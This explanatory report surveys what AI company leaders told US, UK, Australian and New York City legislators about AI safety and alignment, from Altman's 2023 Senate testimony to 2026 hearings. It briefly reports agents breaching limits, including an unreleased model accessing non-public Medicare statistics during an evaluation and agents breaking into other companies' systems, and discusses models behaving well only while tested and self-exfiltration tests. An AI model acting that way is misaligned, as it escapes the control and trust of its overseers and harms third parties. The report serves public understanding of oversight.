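# What AI Company Leaders Have Told Legislators About AI Safety and Alignment

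## What is an alignment assurance, and in what forms do legislators receive one?

Since May 2023, the heads of the leading artificial intelligence (AI) companies, and senior staff sent in their place, have testified to legislators in the United States, the United Kingdom and Australia. The companies include OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT), Anthropic (which makes Claude), and the larger technology firms Google, Microsoft, Meta and IBM. Legislators have asked whether the systems are safe, how the companies know, and how much government oversight they would accept. Much of the testimony concerns frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time.

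An alignment assurance is a statement to legislators that a company's systems, methods or plans keep AI under control or will do so. It may be praise of a chatbot, a description of a testing programme or a pledge about future releases, and different evidence bears on each.

### Alignment and product safety

Alignment means making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers and users intend, including when the system is more capable than its overseers. Product safety is narrower and concerns how a released model behaves towards users, for example whether it refuses harmful requests.

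When a chatbot refuses to give someone a bomb recipe, that is product safety, and anyone with an account can check it by asking again in other words or another language. Alignment concerns, for example, whether an agent, a model that works on a computer by itself, stays inside a network that a company has forbidden it to leave, even when nobody is watching and the answer to its task is on an outside website. This is much harder to check, because every test is a way of watching, and a system that recognises a test may behave well only while the test lasts. The same model could refuse every bomb recipe and still break its limits as an agent.

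Something close to the second case happened in 2026. The Straits Times reported in *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) that on 18 June an unreleased OpenAI model got into non-public statistics of Medicare, Australia's national health insurance system, while searching for answers during an evaluation. OpenAI learnt of it in August. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* defines "misalignment", the industry's word for such behaviour, as AI systems taking actions their human users did not intend.

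Witnesses do not separate alignment from product safety. Tom Duff Gordon, an OpenAI vice-president, told British members of parliament (MPs) that the company had scrapped the release of a model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it "didn't refuse enough, it hadn't progressed enough with alignment", according to LBC's *OpenAI 'not racing to the bottom' on AI safety, MPs told*. Refusals belong to product safety, so he was describing two problems. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, used the term differently before the US Senate in May 2023, when he said that society as a whole should decide what AI systems "get aligned to". That is a question about which values to aim at, and a company could answer it perfectly and still lack a method for making a system hold to those values.

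### How developers train and test their models

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is training a model towards the answers that human raters prefer. It usually runs in four steps:

1. Developers begin with a model that has learnt to predict text from a very large body of writing.
2. The model gives two or more answers to the same request, and human raters pick the better one.
3. Developers fit a second model, the reward model, to those choices. It gives each answer a score *r*, and the usual formula for the chance that a rater prefers answer A to answer B is 1 / (1 + e^(r(B) − r(A))). Equal scores mean an even chance; a lead of two points means about 88%.
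4. The original model answers many more requests, the reward model scores the answers, and training shifts the original model towards high scores, with a penalty for drifting too far from its starting point.

The procedure therefore rewards output that raters are predicted to approve of. This works well for refusals, since a rater can see whether the model handed over the recipe. It works much less well for behaviour that raters never see, or for work too difficult for them to judge, where a persuasive wrong answer may score as highly as a right one. Altman told the senators that RLHF was one way to give a model values. Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University who testified beside him, objected that developers only check whether something resembles examples that people have already labelled, which falls short of understanding harm.

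Red teaming means having experts try to make a model misbehave before its release. They might disguise a forbidden request as fiction, or split it into harmless-looking pieces. Each success shows the developers a specific fault to fix. If a red team finds nothing, the model may still have faults that other people, or the same people with more time or access, would find.

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model can do something hazardous, such as help build a weapon or act on its own against instructions. In 2023, Altman gave the example of testing whether a model can "self-replicate and self-exfiltrate", meaning copy itself and get its own files out of the company's computers. Testers typically break the hazard into tasks, give the model tools and repeated attempts, and compare its success rate with a threshold. The result doesn't show whether the model is inclined to do what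 it can do. If a model cannot copy itself, it is safe in that respect however badly aligned it is. Once it can, safety depends on its alignment or on outside barriers such as monitoring and restricted network access. A low score is also less reliable when testers make too little effort, because they can fail to draw out an ability that the model has.

### Five kinds of claim

Company witnesses make five kinds of statements about safety: claims about a released model, claims about company process, claims about the state of the science, promises, and admissions of ignorance.

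Claims about a released model are the easiest to check. Altman told the Senate that GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, was more likely to "refuse harmful requests than any other widely deployed model of similar capability". An outsider can test this by sending the same harmful requests to GPT-4 and its rivals and counting the refusals, provided that the companies keep those versions available and the testers agree on what counts as harmful. Vaguer claims are harder to check. Lord Booth-Smith, who heads Anthropic's policy work in Europe, the Middle East and Africa, told MPs of the company's deployed models that "we think they are safe". Counting refusals can't show whether the models are safe, though a serious incident would be evidence that they aren't.

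Claims about company process describe what staff do before and after a release. "We test models for dangerous capabilities and concerning behavior," an OpenAI executive wrote to the New York City Council, as quoted in CBS News' *New York City Council holds landmark AI oversight hearing*. Most of the evidence for such a claim is internal, such as dated test reports and records of who approved a release and what objections they overruled. Outside testers and former employees can confirm or contradict parts of the claim. Even if it is accurate, the released model may have a fault that months of testing missed.

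Some claims concern the state of the science. Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer, told the Senate in May 2023, "These systems are within our control today, as are the solutions." Marcus, speaking next, said that "we cannot remotely guarantee that they're safe". Deciding between them takes published research that other laboratories can repeat and the judgement of scientists who do not work for the developers, because company records and counts of refusals cannot settle the question.

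No one can verify a promise about future conduct when a witness makes it, and how easily anyone can check it later depends on its wording. In October 2026 Julie Menin, the speaker of the New York City Council, asked companies to commit to not releasing any model that failed an internal test or an evaluation by a third party they had not chosen. Morgan Dwyer of OpenAI replied that the company would not release models that it does not consider safe (ABC Color, *Las empresas de IA defienden sus controles de seguridad ante el Concejo*, 2026). Menin's commitment would have tied release to test results that others could look up, whereas OpenAI could break Dwyer's promise only by releasing a model that the company itself considered unsafe.

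At the same hearing, Menin asked the witnesses to quantify the risk of a worst-case catastrophe. Dwyer began her answer with "I don't know" and went on to call even a 1% chance unacceptable, according to KSAT's *AI industry insiders voice alarms to NYC council* (2026). Her admission of ignorance can also be checked, because her company's internal estimates, if any exist, would show that it had a figure and withheld it. Anthropic's witness, Logan Graham, said that his company does publish how likely it thinks certain threats are. Alice Friend of Google said that the science is not yet rigorous enough to give precise probabilities for some catastrophic risks. If she is right, estimates such as Anthropic's can be honest and still be little better than informed guesses.

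Few bodies outside the companies can do any of this checking. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, tests models before release, but only those that companies choose to hand over. Infobae's *OpenAI y Anthropic le pidieron al Parlamento británico que los regule* (2026) reports that the institute's director, Henry de Zoete, told MPs it does not certify the models. The MPs' committee later found that developers apply different safety thresholds and judge for themselves whether their systems meet them, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security*.

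### The forms of testimony

Sworn oral testimony is the most public form. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024), the printed record of the May 2023 hearing, shows the chair, Senator Richard Blumenthal, swearing in the witnesses, which he said was the committee's custom. Each senator then had seven minutes. Senators can challenge a vague answer immediately, but the time limit encourages short replies. One senator asked Altman which capabilities should trigger licensing, a rule that developers need government permission to build or release a model above some threshold. Altman first offered to follow up with the senator's office and named two capabilities only when pressed.

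A written statement is the prepared text that a witness files with the committee, usually longer than the spoken opening. Altman's spoken opening takes up little more than a page of the record, while his written statement takes up about thirteen. Company staff have time to weigh every word of a written statement, so an unqualified commitment or a careful omission in it means more than an unplanned one under questioning.

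After a hearing, senators may send the witness written questions, called questions for the record, and the committee prints the answers with the transcript. Four senators sent them to Altman in 2023, and his answers came with an attachment of roughly sixty pages. Written answers often contain specific facts because the company can look them up. But they arrive after the cameras have left, and senators cannot interrupt them. The printed volume with Altman's answers did not appear until 2024.

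Companies give legislators some assurances privately, in closed briefings. Opening a later hearing, Senator Blumenthal recalled that Altman had sat in his office and assured him of safeguards, "red teams, all kinds of guardrails" (Hendrix, 2024, *Transcript*). The public knows of that assurance only from the senator's recollection, so nobody can compare its exact wording with what the company did afterwards.

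A statement at an invited forum falls somewhere between hearing testimony and a briefing. In September 2023 Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, hosted more than 20 guests, including Altman, Elon Musk and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg, at a closed-door "AI Insight Forum." Senator Elizabeth Warren complained that individual senators could not ask questions in the morning session, according to ITPro Today's *Tech Titans Including Musk, Zuckerberg Gather on Capitol Hill To Talk AI*. Outsiders had to rely largely on what participants chose to tell reporters.

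Legislators can also write to a company. In August 2026, 29 members of the House of Representatives wrote to OpenAI and 22 wrote to Anthropic after the companies disclosed that their agents had broken into other companies' systems during security tests (Reuters, *US House Democrats seek answers from OpenAI, Anthropic over rogue AI agents*). The OpenAI letter contained 23 questions and set a deadline of 24 August (Stanciuc, 2026, *Congress sends OpenAI 23 questions and a 24 August deadline*), but only the Speaker of the House could bring the chief executives in to answer under oath.

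### The main hearings, May 2023 to October 2026

The table lists only some of the hearings. ITPro Today counted at least ten congressional committee hearings on AI in 2023 before Schumer's forum, and the Senate heard company leaders again in May 2025. The dates, witnesses and titles of the later Senate hearings come from the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2023) and *Oversight of AI* (2024), and those of the October 2026 London session come from the UK Parliament's *AI adoption, safety and governance* (2026). Computer Weekly's *Transnational AI regulation needed to protect human rights in the UK* covers the February session in London. For Sydney, KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks 'not good enough'* names witnesses, and MLex's *New parliamentary committee on AI to be established in Australia* (2026) gives the committee's task. Ya Libnan's *AI researcher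 warns 'we are racing to build and grow our own* (2026) adds the subject of the New York hearing and the witnesses' jobs.

| Date | Body | Company witnesses | Sworn? | Stated subject | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 May 2023 | US Senate Judiciary subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law | Sam Altman (OpenAI), Christina Montgomery (IBM) | Yes | Rules for artificial intelligence | Senate Judiciary Committee |
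| 25 July 2023 | Same subcommittee | Dario Amodei (Anthropic) | Committee custom | Principles for regulation | Senate Judiciary Committee |
| 17 September 2024 | Same subcommittee | None; former OpenAI and Google staff testified | Committee custom | Insiders' perspectives | Senate Judiciary Committee |
| 25 February 2026 | UK Joint Committee on Human Rights | Ginny Badanes (Microsoft), Rob Sherman (Meta) | Unconfirmed | Human rights and the regulation of AI | Computer Weekly |
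| 5 October 2026 | New York City Council | Morgan Dwyer (OpenAI), Logan Graham (Anthropic), Alice Friend (Google), Shane Cahill (Meta) | Yes | Risks and regulation of AI | ABC Color, Ya Libnan |
| 6 October 2026 | Australian joint select committee on AI | Jason Kwon (OpenAI), Dave Orr and Jeff Bleich (Anthropic); Microsoft and Google executives also present | Unconfirmed | AI's impact on national security, productivity, competitiveness and living standards | KBC, MLex |
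| 13 October 2026 | UK Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee | Lord Booth-Smith (Anthropic), Tom Duff Gordon (OpenAI), Owen Larter (Google DeepMind), Rob Sherman (Meta) | Unconfirmed | AI adoption, safety and governance | UK Parliament |

OpenAI and Anthropic sent their chief executives to the Senate in 2023. None of the named witnesses in October 2026 was a chief executive, and The Straits Times reported that Altman declined to attend in Sydney. Most of the named witnesses were policy staff, who can explain their company's position on regulation but did not run its tests. Anthropic was a partial exception, since its witnesses included Graham, who leads its Frontier Red Team, and Orr, its head of safeguards.

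## What did Sam Altman tell the Senate about safety in May 2023?

Sam Altman testified to a subcommittee of the Senate Judiciary Committee on 16 May 2023, about six months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Quartz's *The executive behind ChatGPT called for Congress to regulate AI* reported that he had never before testified about his work as chief executive, and that congressional hearings on technology are typically antagonistic. This one was friendly, and Senator Blumenthal opened it with a recording of software imitating his voice, reading a speech that ChatGPT had written. Senators of both parties said Congress had failed on social media and should not repeat the mistake. Senator Dick Durbin, who chaired the full committee, said he could not recall large companies ever coming before senators to "plead with us to regulate them", according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's record.

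Altman gave the Senate a written statement, sworn answers during a hearing of almost three hours, and a letter of 22 June answering the questions for the record. He made his most precise claims about GPT-4 in the written statement and went furthest in accepting regulation when speaking.

### The written statement

In *Testimony before the U.S. Senate*, Altman (2023) used GPT-4, released that March, as his main example of how OpenAI makes a model safe. He wrote that after developing the model, OpenAI spent more than six months evaluating, testing and improving it before release. Outside experts red-teamed it, looking for false statements, hateful content, disinformation and information that could help spread weapons. To address the problems, OpenAI reduced the amount of erotic text in the training data and, after training, relied mainly on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

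Altman said that GPT-4 refused more than 99% of requests for content that OpenAI's usage policies disallow. He said it was 82% less likely than GPT-3.5, the older model behind the first version of ChatGPT, to answer such requests and 40% more likely to produce factual content.

The 99% is an absolute rate, so GPT-4 could still have answered up to one in every hundred disallowed requests. The 82% is relative, meaning that GPT-4 answered such requests 18% as often as GPT-3.5 did. If both numbers came from the same test, and GPT-4 answered 1% of the requests, GPT-3.5 would have answered about 5.6% (1 ÷ 0.18). Altman did not say whether they came from the same test. A footnote traces the 99% to the GPT-4 System Card, OpenAI's published report on the model's risks, while the 82%, which appears in a passage about protecting children, has no footnote.

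Both figures also depend on which requests the testers used, since a model will refuse plainly worded requests more often than disguised ones. The refusals may not have held up outside OpenAI's own tests, and even a perfect score would have measured only product safety.

Altman wrote that OpenAI maintained "strict internal security controls". He said that outside testers regularly tried to break into its systems, and that it had controls against staff who might take a model or its data. OpenAI shared the weights of its most powerful models only with Microsoft. Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and a thief would need them to run it. Altman presented these measures mainly as protection for the company's intellectual property. They would also matter if a model tried to copy itself out of the company's systems, but he did not make that connection in the statement.

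He also offered OpenAI's legal structure as a reason for trust. A nonprofit fully controlled the for-profit business. Most of the nonprofit's directors were independent, and those directors held no shares. Binding legal commitments capped what investors and employees could earn, and the nonprofit alone would govern artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI that can match people at most kinds of work. Microsoft, which had invested billions of dollars, had no board seat. At the hearing he told Senator John Kennedy that he owned no equity in OpenAI and was paid enough for health insurance.

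Gary Marcus, the professor testifying beside him, found the structure less reassuring. He quoted OpenAI's original promise to work "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return" and said that the company was now largely beholden to Microsoft. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, disputed a similar charge from Elon Musk in a CNBC interview, saying that a nonprofit board controlled OpenAI, according to GeekWire's *OpenAI's Sam Altman calls for incredible scrutiny of major AI tech companies* (2023). Both could be right, since Nadella was describing legal control and Marcus was describing dependence on money and computers. The structure only settles who makes the final decision on a release. The directors would still need some way of knowing that a model was dangerous, and the arrangement protects the public only as long as the company keeps it.

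### What he said about alignment

Altman used the word "alignment" twice in his written statement, once to praise Microsoft's "unique alignment with our values" and once in the name of the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that had tested whether GPT-4 could carry out certain actions on its own. At the hearing, he talked about aligning models only in reply to Senator Cory Booker, and each time he was asking whose values the systems should follow. He did not use the word "alignment" in his replies of 22 June.

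Altman came closest to the technical problem when Senator Chris Coons asked whether giving a model a written set of principles, a method called constitutional AI, would work better than training it on examples of harmful content. Altman said that giving models values at the outset was extremely important and that reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) was "another way of doing that same thing". He said developers could use human-written or synthetic data, but either way they were telling the model which values to reflect.

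This answer was also about choosing the values, and Altman assumed that a trained model would keep to them. Marcus told Senator Mazie Hirono that a system that really understands harm might require new technology. He asked for public money for research into making models more trustworthy. Altman never said whether OpenAI had, or was looking for, a way to control a system more capable than its overseers, and no senator asked him directly.

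### The "biggest nightmare" exchange

In his opening remarks, Blumenthal said that the loss of huge numbers of jobs was perhaps his "biggest nightmare". When he questioned Altman, he quoted Altman's earlier statement that superhuman machine intelligence is "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity", and suggested that Altman might have had jobs in mind. He then asked what Altman's biggest nightmare was and whether he shared the concern about losing jobs.

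The line comes from *Machine intelligence, part 1*, a blog post by Altman. He published it before OpenAI's founding, according to a note in *Sam Altman's 2015 blog posts machine intelligence*, a copy on the discussion site LessWrong. The next sentence of the post shows that he was writing about extinction, which rules out Blumenthal's reading. Altman wrote that other threats, such as an engineered virus, were more certain to happen but were unlikely to "destroy every human in the universe".

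Altman answered the question about jobs by saying that he expected a significant effect on employment, though its shape was very hard to predict, and that he believed there would be far better jobs afterwards. He said it was important to think of GPT-4 as "a tool, not a creature", and that people have a great deal of control over it. He described it as good at tasks rather than whole jobs, although he thought it would automate some jobs entirely. He did not correct the senator about the quotation or name a nightmare.

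Blumenthal then turned to the other two witnesses. Christina Montgomery of IBM talked about training workers. Marcus thought AGI would eventually replace a large fraction of human jobs, perhaps 50 years from now. He added that he did not believe employment was Altman's worst fear. Altman had "never told us what his worst fear actually is", Marcus said, and it was relevant to find out.

Altman told Blumenthal that his worst fears were that "we, the field, the technology, the industry cause significant harm to the world", which he said could happen in many different ways. He said this was a big part of why he and his colleagues had started OpenAI. He added that if the technology went wrong, it could "go quite wrong", and that OpenAI wanted to work with the government to prevent that.

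Altman's second reply was franker than his first, but still general. "Significant harm to the world" could mean mass fraud, a pandemic or human extinction, and each would need different laws. In his defence, his first answer followed the senator's framing of the question. He may also have thought that a chief executive who talked about human extinction would seem to be advertising his product's power. Still, he was under oath, and he was the obvious person to explain his own words.

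The remark about tools also moved the discussion to a different kind of system. Blumenthal had quoted a sentence about machines more intelligent than people, and Altman replied by describing GPT-4, a model that mostly answered a message and waited for the next. People did have a good deal of control over a chatbot like that. Altman had reasoned the same way in his written statement, where he said OpenAI could not foresee every abuse or failure largely because the systems were "still human-directed". Refusals, monitoring and usage rules are sensible remedies if users are the source of the danger, but they do much less against a system that does something neither its users nor its developers asked for.

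Marcus thought AI products were already moving beyond chatbots. A few weeks after OpenAI let outside developers connect ChatGPT to other software, somebody had built Auto-GPT, a program that gives a language model access to the internet and to source code. He told Hirono that it frightened him and that he wanted an outside agency to check such products for security problems before release.

Later that month, Altman wrote about the larger danger more directly than he had spoken about it in the Senate, in *Governance of superintelligence*, a post on OpenAI's website with Brockman and Sutskever. They argued that it would be "unintuitively risky and difficult" to prevent the creation of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. They wrote that even something like a global surveillance regime might not be enough to prevent it, and concluded, "So we have to get it right."

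Near the end of the hearing, Altman said it was appropriate that the senators had spent most of their time on current risks, but that much more capable systems were "maybe not super far" away and they should also discuss how to confront the challenges those systems would bring. Blumenthal agreed, mentioning that he had talked to Altman privately. Marcus said he had almost never sat so close to Altman, and that Altman's sincerity about his fears was physically apparent in a way that television did not convey.

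### Deciding that a model is safe enough

Coons also asked how OpenAI decides that a model is safe enough to release. Altman described iterative deployment, the company's term for releasing systems while they are "still relatively weak and deeply imperfect" so that people and institutions have time to understand them and find their limits. He said that building a very powerful system in secret and then "dropping it on the world all at once" would not go well. He added that a model had to meet a safety bar before release, and that in the months after GPT-4's training his staff had been testing it and deciding "what the standards were going to be".

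So OpenAI was deciding what counted as passing while it tested the model. That is understandable in a new field, because testers often don't know what to measure until they have seen what a model does. But "over six months of testing" describes how long the company worked on the model, and gives no fixed standard that GPT-4 could have failed.

Marcus wanted someone outside the company to decide, through a safety review before widespread release. He compared this to the Food and Drug Administration's review of medicines, in which the developer must show that the benefits outweigh the harms. He was most worried about companies releasing a product to 100 million people without any external review. He said a release to one million or ten million users was less worrying because the company could find problems while they were still small. Altman's approach works best for mistakes that many users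 notice and the company can correct afterwards, such as false answers. An outside review before release is more useful where the first serious failure could do lasting damage, though reviewers will miss problems they don't think to test for.

Altman described more outside scrutiny in his spoken testimony than he had in writing. He had written that before each release OpenAI "engages external experts for feedback", that ARC had carried out a "preliminary" evaluation of GPT-4, and that the company was exploring further ways to have outsiders validate its models. In his sworn opening statement, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's record, he said that OpenAI engages external experts for "detailed reviews and independent audits" before releasing any new system. In an audit, an outsider usually checks something against a set standard and can report that it failed. Feedback from experts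 and one preliminary evaluation fall short of that. No senator asked him which audits he meant.

Hawley asked about the six-month pause proposed in an open letter that Marcus had signed, which would have halted training of systems more powerful than GPT-4. Altman said that OpenAI was not training what would become GPT-5 and had no plans to do so in the next six months. But he thought the letter framed the issue wrongly, since nobody had decided what should happen after the six months. He said the important things were audits, red teaming and safety standards that a model must pass before training. He expected that OpenAI would one day find something it did not understand and would need to stop, but said it had so far seen nothing to suggest that training the next model would be dangerous in itself.

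Altman had to be more exact about the tests when he answered the senators' written questions. At the hearing, he had told Kennedy that the law should include "specific tests that a model has to pass" before release, and had agreed to send him the information. Kennedy then asked in writing for a list of the tests a model must pass before OpenAI deploys it.

Altman (2023), in *Questions for the Record*, replied without a list. He described what he called a snapshot of a process that the company was constantly refining:

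- A completely new model goes through extensive testing, while a small change to an existing model gets only some of the tests.
- A safety board reviews models that are likely to have much greater or more novel capabilities than those already released. It can order further technical and social analysis.
- Models with technical features comparable to released ones do not go to the board, though they may still go through a range of evaluations.
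- OpenAI "sometimes" sets a numerical target, such as refusing a certain percentage of requests in one category of risk.
- At other times it asks whether its understanding of the risk has "converged" to a reasonably stable point that it believes to be sufficiently safe.

Convergence is reasonable to look for, but it is hard to use as a test because red teamers also stop finding problems when they run out of ideas. The company also decides on its own whether the remaining risk is low enough. The letter showed that even OpenAI did not yet have a fixed set of tests that legislators could write into law.

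Kennedy had also asked for a list of OpenAI's dangerous-capability evaluations. Altman enclosed the GPT-4 System Card and gave page numbers for the safety challenges, evaluations and mitigations. He wrote that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft were still actively researching standardised evaluations. He expected their work to develop alongside public policy on "meaningful and effective yardsticks", which implies that nobody had such yardsticks in June 2023.

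The letter has little else about safety research. Much of it deals with copyright, liability and children, the subjects of most of the other questions. Altman told Durbin that OpenAI trains its systems to refuse to produce hateful, violent or suicidal content, that it screens out users under 13, and that it does not sell advertisements or try to maximise the time people spend with ChatGPT. He explained in answer to Blumenthal how training data teaches a model statistical patterns.

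### The proposal for licences

News coverage of the hearing focused mainly on Altman's request for regulation. PBS's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman testifies before Senate Judiciary Committee* reported that he had proposed a US or global agency to license the most powerful AI systems and revoke licences when necessary. He was more cautious in his written statement than in his spoken testimony, and more cautious still in the letter of 22 June.

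| Subject | Written statement | At the hearing | Letter of 22 June |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licensing | The government "should consider" licensing or registration above a threshold of capabilities | A new agency that grants licences and can withdraw them | Support for registration, disclosure and licensing of future models, with no mention of an agency |
| Safety standards | Experts and organisations of many kinds develop and regularly update them | Specific tests that a model must pass before release | Licensees "could be required" to assess risks and adopt strong safeguards |
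| Outside checks | Internal and external testing before release, with published results | Independent audits against stated thresholds | Voluntary commitments by companies on testing before release |
| Other countries | Licensing on a global scale and possible oversight by governments together | The US leads, followed by something similar to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) | Existing national and international efforts, made consistent with each other |

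Altman took a stronger position under questioning. Senator Lindsey Graham compared AI with nuclear power, which nobody in the US may generate without a licence, and asked whether Altman's tools should need one too. "Yes. We've been calling for this," Altman said. He said he would be enthusiastic about a new agency, and that it should clearly have the power to put a company out of business by withdrawing its licence. Montgomery disagreed about the agency because she thought existing regulators could handle many of the issues, but she accepted that some tools might need licences.

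Kennedy asked each witness which rules they would make if they were in charge for a day. Altman proposed a licensing agency, safety standards based on evaluations of dangerous capabilities, and independent audits by experts who could say whether a model met the stated thresholds. When Kennedy asked whether Altman would be qualified to run the agency, he said he loved his current job and offered to recommend other people.

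Altman did not want licences for the models that existed in 2023. When Hirono said she could not imagine a licensing scheme for so vast a technology, he told her that licensing was for systems on the way to AGI. He told Senator Jon Ossoff that the easiest way to set the threshold would be by compute, the amount of calculation that goes into training a model, though the threshold would have to change as developers found more efficient methods. He preferred a threshold based on what a model can do, and suggested that it cover models able to manipulate people's behaviour or beliefs, or to help create new biological agents.

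As Altman said, a capability threshold is closer to the actual danger, but it creates a problem that nobody at the hearing raised. He had proposed licences for developing models as well as for releasing them. Before training, a company knows roughly how much compute it will use, but it learns what the model can do only after the training that needed a licence. A regulator would have to rely on forecasts of a model's abilities, or use compute to decide who needs permission to train and capabilities to decide who may release.

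Earlier in the hearing, Altman had told Hawley that the ability of "these models" to manipulate and persuade was one of his greatest concerns, with a presidential election due the following year. If his example of manipulation means that persuasion is enough to put a model above the licensing threshold, GPT-4 might already have needed the licence that he told Hirono was meant for later systems.

Altman acknowledged that calling for an international body "sounds naive", but pointed to the IAEA, which inspects nuclear sites, as a precedent. Training the best models takes large numbers of specialised chips, and he argued that the US could use its influence over the chip supply chain and the companies to set standards that other countries would have to join. Graham objected that no such system would work without China. Altman replied that it did not have to be a world organisation, as long as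 the controls had global effect.

### Would licences protect OpenAI from competitors?

A licensing requirement can keep out rivals as well as dangerous products, because large companies can hire lawyers and testers to satisfy a regulator, while a start-up with ten employees may give up. Senator Peter Welch, who had concluded that Congress needed to create an agency, asked the witnesses what could go wrong with one.

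Altman himself raised two concerns about regulation. It might slow American companies so much that China or another country made faster progress, and it might impose a burden that "a company like us could handle but a smaller one couldn't". He said the pressure should fall on OpenAI, Google and the few others at the front, while small start-ups and open-source projects (which publish their models for anyone to use) should have room to work. They would still have to follow some rules, because people can do great harm with a smaller model.

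Marcus put the charge more sharply, saying the obvious danger was regulatory capture, in which an agency comes to serve the companies it supervises. He said the government could appear to be acting while little happened, and the regulatory burden would keep out "the little players". Hawley said this had usually happened to American agencies over the past hundred years. Blumenthal warned that rules could help "the big guys" get bigger. He also doubted that a new agency would have enough scientists, and told the witnesses that if it did not, "you guys will run circles around" it.

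Altman responded to these concerns by saying that only developers of models above a capability threshold would need a licence, so developers of less capable models would not bear its cost. He also argued that very few companies would ever train the most advanced models because of the resources required, and that this would benefit the public because there would be fewer companies to watch closely. He told Booker there needed to be "incredible scrutiny on us and our competitors". On concentration of power, he said OpenAI was giving many people access to the technology by letting other businesses build products on its models.

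The threshold answers the objection well for researchers and small firms, but much less well for a company that wants to overtake OpenAI. That company would need permission just as it became a serious competitor, when OpenAI would already have the staff, the records and experience with the agency. OpenAI might also have influenced the tests, since Altman told Hawley that he wanted to build on the standards it had used for GPT-4. Businesses that build on OpenAI's models are its customers and depend on it for access.

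On the other hand, the cost of a licence might hardly matter compared with the cost of training a frontier model. If nearly everyone already lacks the money and chips to compete, the agency would not be what keeps them out, and the public would at least get some oversight of the companies that remain. Whether licensing protects incumbents depends largely on details that Altman left open, such as who writes the tests, how long approval takes and whether an applicant can appeal. Altman acknowledged in June that there were "many open questions", including how to define the models covered and how to avoid burdening smaller firms unduly.

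Hawley proposed a different remedy, letting people harmed by AI sue the companies in federal court. Altman asked whether people could not sue already, then said that clearer laws would definitely be a good thing. Marcus did not want to rule out lawsuits but thought they would be too slow, since litigation can take ten years or more. Replying to Durbin's written question about liability, Altman asked for a system that divided responsibility among AI companies, the businesses that build on their models, and users. He wrote that overly strict liability could lead companies to censor what their systems offer. Lawsuits would not require OpenAI to get permission beforehand and come only after the harm, so they are a poor substitute for a licence if the worst outcomes are as bad as Altman had written in 2015.

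Blumenthal ended by recalling that many industries tell Congress they favour rules in general and then oppose every specific rule, but he sensed that the willingness he saw at this hearing was "genuine and authentic". Altman next testified to Congress in May 2025, when he stressed that ill-considered regulation must not slow American AI (Fortune, 2025).

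## What did other AI companies tell the Senate in 2023?

On 25 July 2023, ten weeks after Altman testified, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, testified before the same Senate subcommittee. Amodei had worked at OpenAI before he co-founded Anthropic, whose stated aim was to lead the industry by example on safety. Two professors testified with him. Yoshua Bengio of the Université de Montréal had shared the 2018 Turing Award, the most prestigious prize in computer science, for his work on deep learning, the method behind today's chatbots. Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, had spent the previous decade studying how people could keep control of machines more capable than humans.

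Four days earlier, seven companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, had announced voluntary safety commitments at the White House. Senator Blumenthal praised the commitments but called them "unspecific and unenforceable", according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's transcript. He wanted the hearing to help senators write a law.

### Amodei's three periods of risk

Amodei (2023), in *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D*, first explained why he was building AI if he thought it so dangerous. He said that its benefits could be profound, and that if the United States gave it up, adversaries would gain its power. He also argued that the best protections against powerful AI often involve powerful AI, so a company at the frontier is well placed to develop them. That last point is a good reason to do research on powerful models, but a weaker reason to sell them unless sales are the only way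 to pay for the research.

He then divided the risks by time:

- Short-term risks were already present or about to be. They included bias, false statements, propaganda and breaches of privacy and copyright.
- Medium-term risks would arrive in two to three years, when AI might be good enough at science and engineering for people to misuse it for large-scale destruction, above all in biology.
- Long-term risks would come as systems acted more on their own and became harder to control. At the extreme, a powerful system without safeguards might threaten humanity as a whole.

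Amodei asked the senators to concentrate on medium-term risks. He thought the long-term risks were "at least potentially real", and he, Bengio and Russell had all signed a public statement that placed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. But he wrote that these risks were too abstract and distant for lawmakers to approach easily, and that it might be best to address nearer dangers first, as practice.

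The practice would help build up testers and a regulator. It would be less useful for alignment, because refusing a person's questions about biological weapons does nothing to stop a system from escaping its developers. The long-term risks may also have been closer than that label suggests, leaving little time to practise. When Blumenthal asked about countermeasures, Amodei said that the risks from truly autonomous models would come later than the biological ones but "might not be a whole lot more than that".

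### The forecast on biological weapons

Amodei based his forecast on the pace of progress. He wrote that the power of an AI system is roughly the product of the number of chips used to train it, the speed of those chips and the effectiveness of the training algorithms. The number of chips was multiplying by two to five each year, their speed was doubling every one to two years, and the algorithms were becoming about twice as efficient each year.

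His lowest figures multiply to growth of nearly six times a year, and his highest to twenty times. Over three years, that is growth of between about 180 and 8,000 times. Even the low end is very large, but the range is wide. The figures also describe only what goes into a model, so forecasting a particular skill requires knowing how that skill improves as the inputs grow.

For biology, Amodei relied on a six-month study that Anthropic had carried out with biosecurity experts. Some steps in making a biological weapon require specialist knowledge that people can't find on Google or in textbooks. The researchers found that AI models at the time could fill in some of these steps, "incompletely and unreliably". Amodei extrapolated that there was a "substantial risk" that AI would fill in all the missing pieces within two to three years, which would let many more people attempt a large-scale attack.

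In his written statement, he made the forecast conditional on nobody putting appropriate safeguards in place. He left that condition out of his spoken opening, which made the danger sound harder to avoid. Near the end of the hearing he gave dates, telling Senator Hawley that he would "really target 2025, 2026, maybe even some chance of 2024".

The senators couldn't check the study. Amodei described it only "at a very coarse level of detail", offered private briefings, and said that the officials he had briefed found the results disquieting. He had a good reason for withholding the details, since a full account of which steps AI could supply would help an attacker. But his most alarming claim was therefore based on unpublished work by a company that wanted the Senate to act on it.

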